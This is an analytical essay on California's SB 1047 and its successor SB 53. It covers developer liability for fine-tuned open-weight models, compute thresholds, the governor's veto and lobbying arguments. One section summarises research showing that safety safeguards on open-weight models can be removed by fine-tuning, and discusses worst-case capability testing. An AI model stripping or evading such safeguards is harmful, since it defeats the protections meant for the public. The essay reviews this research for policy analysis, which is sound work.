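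Mowshowitz thought that the original developer should be responsible if someone fine-tunes a covered model into a dangerous version. He rejected the analogy to supplying blank paper for an instruction book, because paper is easy to find and most of the book's cost lies in choosing the words. The developer of a covered model has spent a fortune on training, while the fine-tuner may spend almost nothing, so releasing the model makes the dangerous version affordable. He accepted that the analogy would hold if the fine-tuning cost about as much as the original training.

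The cost argument is good but doesn't settle Moran's example, in which the dangerous knowledge comes from the manuals. Mowshowitz wrote that the test should be whether the fine-tuned model helps much more than the manuals would alone. The developer has contributed little if the model merely repeats the manuals, but if it can explain them to someone who could not otherwise follow them, the extra help comes from the general ability that the developer paid for.

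Calvin's overview of the August amendments applies a similar test. If a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer has not materially enabled the harm. By this test, releasing xlr8harder's untrained weights would not materially enable harm. The test would rarely help the developer of a model that cost $100 million to train, because few criminals could build one themselves.

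Others, including Jeremy Howard, wanted the law to regulate how models are used instead. In *What Policy Makers Need to Know About AI* (2024), Howard distinguished between releasing a model, which only publishes a file of numbers, and deploying it in a system that affects people. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued in his newsletter *The Batch* in June 2024 that safety is a property of applications. He gave the example of a blender, whose safety nobody can judge by examining its electric motor. The Chamber of Commerce held that liability should rest with the user who intends the harm, since a developer cannot foresee or block every use. Openness also has safety benefits, since independent experts can examine an open model but cannot see the inner workings of a closed one, as the Assembly committee's staff noted.

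Ng's comparison works well when a manufacturer puts the motor in a product for the public, because the law can regulate that manufacturer. It works less well for someone who downloads a model to commit a crime, which was the case Mowshowitz had in mind. When Howard complained that the bill discouraged openness, Mowshowitz replied that every developer faced the same rules. If developers of open models found the rules harder to meet, he argued, this was because they had no way to guard against misuse after release.

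Mowshowitz acknowledged that if models kept improving and nobody found a way to make open weights safe, the bill might in effect cap the abilities of open models at some unknown level above GPT-4. Closed models might escape the cap because their developers could use safeguards that don't work on open ones. Ball had feared much the same outcome, but expected it sooner.

In June, Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who thinks a developer's responsibility should end as soon as someone fine-tunes its model is close to wanting no rules for open models. This slightly overstates the case, because a developer responsible only for the model as released would still have to answer for accidents and for dangerous abilities it had made no attempt to restrict. But such a rule would do little to prevent deliberate misuse, because a developer could satisfy it with safeguards that are trivial to remove.

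### Evidence on open-weight safeguards

Much of Mowshowitz's case depends on the technical claim in his May post that "open weights are unsafe and nothing can fix this". Later research supports him on safeguards that developers add after the main training. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues (2024) re-examined defences designed to survive fine-tuning. Small changes to the tests made these defences fail, and the researchers warned that such evaluations can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

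Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In his May post, Mowshowitz dismissed this approach as well, telling developers who planned to rely on a model's lack of some "compact data set" to find another plan. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text on dangerous biology. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to train the missing knowledge back in with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times better than existing defences added after training.

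This is real evidence against "nothing can fix this", and it makes Moran's chemistry-free model look more sensible, but it has important limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool. The attacks were also small by the bill's standards, with extra training that came to well under 1 percent of the original, whereas the developer of a model just over the 10^26 threshold would have been responsible for fine-tuning of up to about 30 percent. Finally, results from small models don't show what would happen with a covered model, which might infer much of the missing knowledge from the rest of its training.

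A developer can also assume that its safeguards will fail and test what the model can do without them, as Mowshowitz recommended. The bill's spring text also counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned a model to reveal them. OpenAI ran a similar test before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, which Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

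OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss suggests that the bill's critics were too pessimistic about whether an open-weight developer could make a serious case for safety before release. But gpt-oss passed because even its worst-case version was not capable enough to cause alarm, so the result did not depend on any safeguard holding up. The same test would give a developer no way to release a model that failed it. A pass also depends on the testing methods available at the time, and the developer cannot recall the weights if someone later finds a better way to draw out the model's capabilities.

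## Compute thresholds, the burden on developers and the veto

SB 1047 put some duties on operators of large computing clusters and, in later versions, on outside auditors, but most fell on developers of covered models, so the definition of "covered model" mattered a great deal. The spring 2024 text used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. For models below it, a second test compared their performance with what 10^26 FLOP would have produced in 2024, using the benchmarks developers commonly use to measure general performance.

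The performance clause allowed for progress in training methods. If a better method halved the compute needed for a given level of ability, a developer could reach the 2024 level with 5×10^25 FLOP and stay under the compute threshold, but the bill would still cover the model because of its performance.

The compute test at one point included the phrase "in 2024", but the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff explained in a footnote that this was a drafting leftover, which Wiener had agreed to remove. The phrase stayed in the performance clause, which didn't specify a date or which model set the standard. A hostile reader could take the standard to be the weakest model that anyone trained with 10^26 FLOP that year. Mowshowitz thought the clause plainly meant the result one would expect from a state-of-the-art training run of that size. Otherwise, it would have no meaning if nobody attempted such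 a run in 2024, and one badly trained model could lower the standard to the level of GPT-3.5. He still wanted the drafters to spell this out.

### Too broad, or anticompetitive

Jeremy Howard thought the definition of a covered model was far too broad. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), a submission to the bill's authors, he wrote that it might include many open models "that pose minimal risk" and "inadvertently criminalize" the work of well-intentioned developers. He gave no example of such a model. Mowshowitz answered that the definition probably covered no model then available, though Meta's future Llama 4 presumably would qualify, and that covered models would not be illegal, but their developers would have rules to follow.

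Seven weeks later, Howard made nearly the opposite criticism in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (2024). He argued that the drafters had applied a definition meant for AI systems to models, so that the bill "fails to cover anything". The August text still defined artificial intelligence as a kind of "machine-based system", and Mowshowitz wrote in the August guide that this should work fine in context.

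Howard's first complaint becomes stronger over time. A commenter on the May post noted that matching 2024's best models would keep getting easier. Mowshowitz agreed that the bill's breadth would eventually become a reasonable concern. By 2027, he wrote, fairly small models might perform like a future GPT-5, and the bill would then apply to many more companies, perhaps none of which could claim an exemption in good faith. He would still have covered these companies, because their models would be just as capable despite the smaller training runs.

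Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, saw the performance clause as protection for large companies. Expensive rules favour big firms, but not if a small firm can escape the rules by building an equally good model more cheaply, which the clause prevented. Mowshowitz denied that the clause was meant to protect large companies. He argued that the drafters cared about dangerous abilities and had used compute as the best available sign of them. He accepted that regulation can entrench large firms and might do so here to some degree, among companies training frontier models. He would have objected if a high score on any single benchmark made a model covered, but the clause referred to general performance.

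Mowshowitz seems right about the purpose, but Chilson's point about costs doesn't depend on anyone's motives. According to the May post, a company that can't do the paperwork can't afford to train the model. That is true of a $100 million training run, but over time the performance clause would have covered runs costing a small fraction of that, without a matching reduction in paperwork. The August guide cites a thinly traded prediction market that gave an 81 percent chance of a yearly audit being available for under $500,000. The spring bill did not require audits, but a fixed cost of $500,000 would equal 0.5 percent of the cost of a $100 million run and 10 percent of the cost of a $5 million one.

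### Startups, academics and leaving California

Howard also predicted that fees and legal costs would keep small firms out, that researchers would avoid promising work for fear of the law, and that talent would leave the state. Mowshowitz replied to most of this that the bill did not apply to the people in question. He was willing to waive the state's fees for small businesses, mainly to remove a talking point. He also suggested that newcomers might benefit from copying larger companies' safety protocols. This was premature in May, when the bill required developers to file their protocols with the state but not to publish them. The duty to publish was added in August.

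Mowshowitz thought California's taxes were a much better reason to leave the state than SB 1047, and that almost nobody the bill affected would care enough to move. He conceded that in a few years, some developers who wanted to release a covered model but could not meet the rules might leave, if leaving put them beyond the law's reach. It is unclear whether leaving would have done so. One reader of the August guide asked what power California would have over a Texas company with a Texas computing cluster and no California staff, a question the guide leaves open.

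Mowshowitz acknowledged that the bill could have hurt startups and academics by limiting the models they could build on. If a developer decided that it could not release a model without unreasonable risk, everyone downstream would lose access to it. He accepted this because he thought such a release would be dangerous. He added that leaving California would not help, since a model cannot be open in Texas and closed in California.

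### The $100 million floor

The 5 June amendments removed the performance clause and added a cost test. A covered model now had to use more than 10^26 FLOP, and that compute had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. Mowshowitz called this "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The bill's reach would have grown every year as training methods improved, but now it would shrink as chips got cheaper and $100 million bought more compute. He expected 10^26 FLOP to cost less than $100 million before the end of 2024. He took two estimates of the cost from Jack Clark, and at the lower one, $70 million, the effective threshold was already about 1.4×10^26 FLOP.

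Mowshowitz blamed the change on lobbyists and false claims about the bill. He hoped the practical loss would be small, because the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million and a developer well behind them could have claimed the limited duty exemption anyway. That exemption was removed from the bill fifteen days later.

The California Assembly's June amendments let regulators update the definition of a covered model starting in 2027. In the version that Mowshowitz reviewed in August, regulators could change the compute threshold, but only a new law could change the $100 million training cost threshold. Since a covered model had to exceed both, lowering the compute threshold would have no effect once 10^26 FLOP cost less than $100 million, so regulators could in practice only make the bill narrower.

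The August guide explains the $100 million floor as a response to distrust of officials. Drafters wanted a rule that could adapt, but critics assumed that officials would use any flexibility to choose the worst possible number. Critics hated the performance clause, and when someone proposed letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold, they predicted that it would never raise the number or would even lower it. A fixed dollar figure "went over much better", but Mowshowitz had heard of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people felt confident that no agency could lower it.

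### The veto message

In spring, critics had said that the bill covered models that were too small, but in his veto message Newsom (2024) objected that it covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models". "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, and a law aimed at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. In his view, it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

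Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and thought the state might well have to act without Congress. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The June amendments had made Newsom's first criticism more accurate. The spring text covered a model that was cheap to train if its general performance matched the 2024 frontier, but by September the bill did not cover such a model, however capable it was. The researcher Ashwinee Panda thought Newsom prescient because developers were learning to pass on large models' abilities through distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's outputs.

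Restoring the clause would still have met only part of the complaint. The clause measured general performance, and a model that designs proteins and does little else might do badly on general benchmarks and still be dangerous. Neither the spring text nor the enrolled bill covered such a model if it was small. Dropping the clause therefore left more small general-purpose models uncovered but made little difference to the specialised ones that Newsom singled out.

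Mowshowitz had already defended the use of compute in the August guide, where he argued that the threshold decides only who has to check a model. The developer then tests what the model can do, and if the tests find nothing dangerous, the remaining duties are light. He still thought benchmark scores were too easy to manipulate to serve as the threshold. This is a good case for using compute to choose which large models to test, but it doesn't address dangerous small models, which nobody would have to test.

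### Mowshowitz's reply

In his response to the veto, Mowshowitz denied that the bill regulated "basic functions". He said it dealt with whether a model was safe to release, and after that a company could use the model for customer service or anything else. This is nearly right, but the enrolled bill, which CalMatters reproduces, also restricted developers' use of their own risky models beyond training and testing, and its audits and yearly reviews continued after release. These duties did not depend on what the model was used for, however, and they did not fall on the business running the customer-service bot.

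Mowshowitz thought rules based on use would fail against catastrophic risks because, as he had told Howard in May, nobody can control what people do with a generally capable model once it is available. He also thought such rules would cost more, since he expected an ever-growing list of things that anyone deploying AI must do or prevent, as in the European Union's AI Act, including the small firms that SB 1047 left alone. Ball was even more worried about this than Mowshowitz. He pointed to a California rule, which followed from one of Newsom's executive orders, that already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

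Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. Less than two weeks earlier, Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect", but he then rejected it for covering too little. Mowshowitz was sure a version with a lower threshold would have had even less chance. He suspected the real reason was concern for the industry, successful lobbying or Newsom's presidential ambitions. The journalist Kelsey Piper agreed that nobody could take the explanation seriously, and Michael Cohen pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough.

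Ball was the only person Mowshowitz found who took at least some of Newsom's words as sincere, but even he suspected that Newsom had timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers game, when few people would be paying attention. Mowshowitz thought Newsom had a motive to do so, because a poll whose wording Ball had helped write found 62 percent in favour of the bill and 25 percent against.

The veto message is more coherent than Mowshowitz allowed. Someone who thinks size is the wrong criterion can consistently complain that the bill burdens harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones. Newsom makes both complaints, since he also warns of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Cohen's point still holds, however, because Newsom proposed no other threshold while the legislature could still have adopted one, nor did he propose one in the message.

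### The stock-price test

Mowshowitz proposed a test of the claim that SB 1047 would have crippled the AI industry. If investors believed it, shares in Nvidia, Google, Meta and Microsoft should have risen when the bill failed. Newsom vetoed it on a Sunday, and Mowshowitz saw no major movement when the markets opened on Monday. Investors might have expected the veto, but he also saw nothing unusual in the share prices on 17 September, when the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent after Newsom's remarks. He gave most weight to Nvidia, because any large drop in AI development would reduce demand for its chips. He acknowledged one complication, possible damage to the quartz supply from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, on which chipmakers depend.

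This is decent evidence against predictions of ruin, such as Perry Metzger's claim that the industry would shut down in California, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. If the bill would have taken 2 percent off Nvidia's value, a 26-point drop in the bill's chances of becoming law should have raised the share price by about 0.5 percent. The veto should have raised it by another 0.4 percent if the chances were still 20 percent. Nvidia's shares often move more than that in a day for no obvious reason, and Mowshowitz was judging price charts by eye, without adjusting for the rest of the market. Most of the startups and open-source projects that Howard worried about have no traded shares, so harm to them would show up in share prices only if it was large enough to affect listed companies.

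### Which models crossed the threshold

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute developers use, puts Llama 3.1 405B, the finished version of Llama-3 400B, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, well under half the threshold. Mowshowitz had said only that the model might or might not qualify. He was more confident that Llama 4 would qualify, but he was wrong. Epoch AI's preliminary estimate for Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, is 5.2×10^25 FLOP. According to a comment on *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, Meta had cancelled a bigger run that could have used about 3×10^26. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4* that Meta also abandoned Behemoth before release because it performed poorly.

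The spring performance clause might still have covered Behemoth. If training methods had become twice as efficient since 2024, 5.2×10^25 FLOP would have been equivalent to slightly more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. It estimated that only two exceeded 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5×10^26. It had no figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP to February 2025, when Grok-3 was released. It projects about 10 such models by 2026 and about 30 (plausibly 10 to 80) by the start of 2027. The forecasts cover notable, publicly known models, and the true number is hard to establish because many developers disclose too little. In July 2026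 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

On these figures, Mowshowitz was right that the threshold would affect only a handful of companies at first, and he seems to have been right that the cost floor would weaken the bill. At $70 million per 10^26 FLOP, training Claude Opus 4 would have cost about $105 million, so even a small fall in prices after early 2024 would have put it below the floor, and the bill would not have covered it.

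Compute has also turned out to be only a rough guide to a model's ability near the frontier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes Grok 4 as pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that other companies had better training methods. This supports both Newsom's doubts about size and the performance clause, which would have covered efficient models as well as wasteful ones.

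### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom recruited experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop new rules. Mowshowitz feared that California would now regulate the uses of AI instead of the models themselves, though he acknowledged that Newsom or his advisers might change their minds.

California continued to address catastrophic risks by regulating models. On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which the *National Law Review* describes as the first state law to impose broad safety and transparency requirements on developers of advanced models. It took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

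SB 53's revenue test serves the same purpose as the $100 million training-cost floor in SB 1047. The California Assembly's staff wrote in July 2025, when the revenue threshold was still $100 million, that the test would avoid overburdening smaller startups. Unlike the old floor, it does not exempt larger and larger models as computing gets cheaper. But it can exempt a small company with a very powerful model, and Out of Control's *More on SB 53* called the bill's thresholds "politically understandable but logically inconsistent".

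SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 draws heavily on the report of Newsom's expert group and leaves out the earlier bill's safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, shutdown capability and penalties tied to computing costs. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) adds that it creates no new liability for harm. The remaining requirements are close to what Mowshowitz had called the heart of SB 1047. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, large developers must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and issue transparency reports. Mowshowitz had warned opponents that they would regret rejecting SB 1047, but the law they got on catastrophic risk was lighter.

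Newsom's worry about small developers applied better to AB 2013, which he had signed shortly before the veto. From January 2026, that law requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians. Mowshowitz pointed out that it has no exception for open models and that someone who modifies a model may also have to file documentation.

SB 53 also gives some support to Mowshowitz's disbelief in the veto message. Newsom signed it even though its compute threshold leaves out small specialised models, as SB 1047's did, and takes no account of where people deploy a system. The experts' report may have changed his mind about compute thresholds. Or he may have minded the threshold less in a law with lighter duties, which would mean that SB 1047's heavier duties mattered more to the veto than his message suggested.
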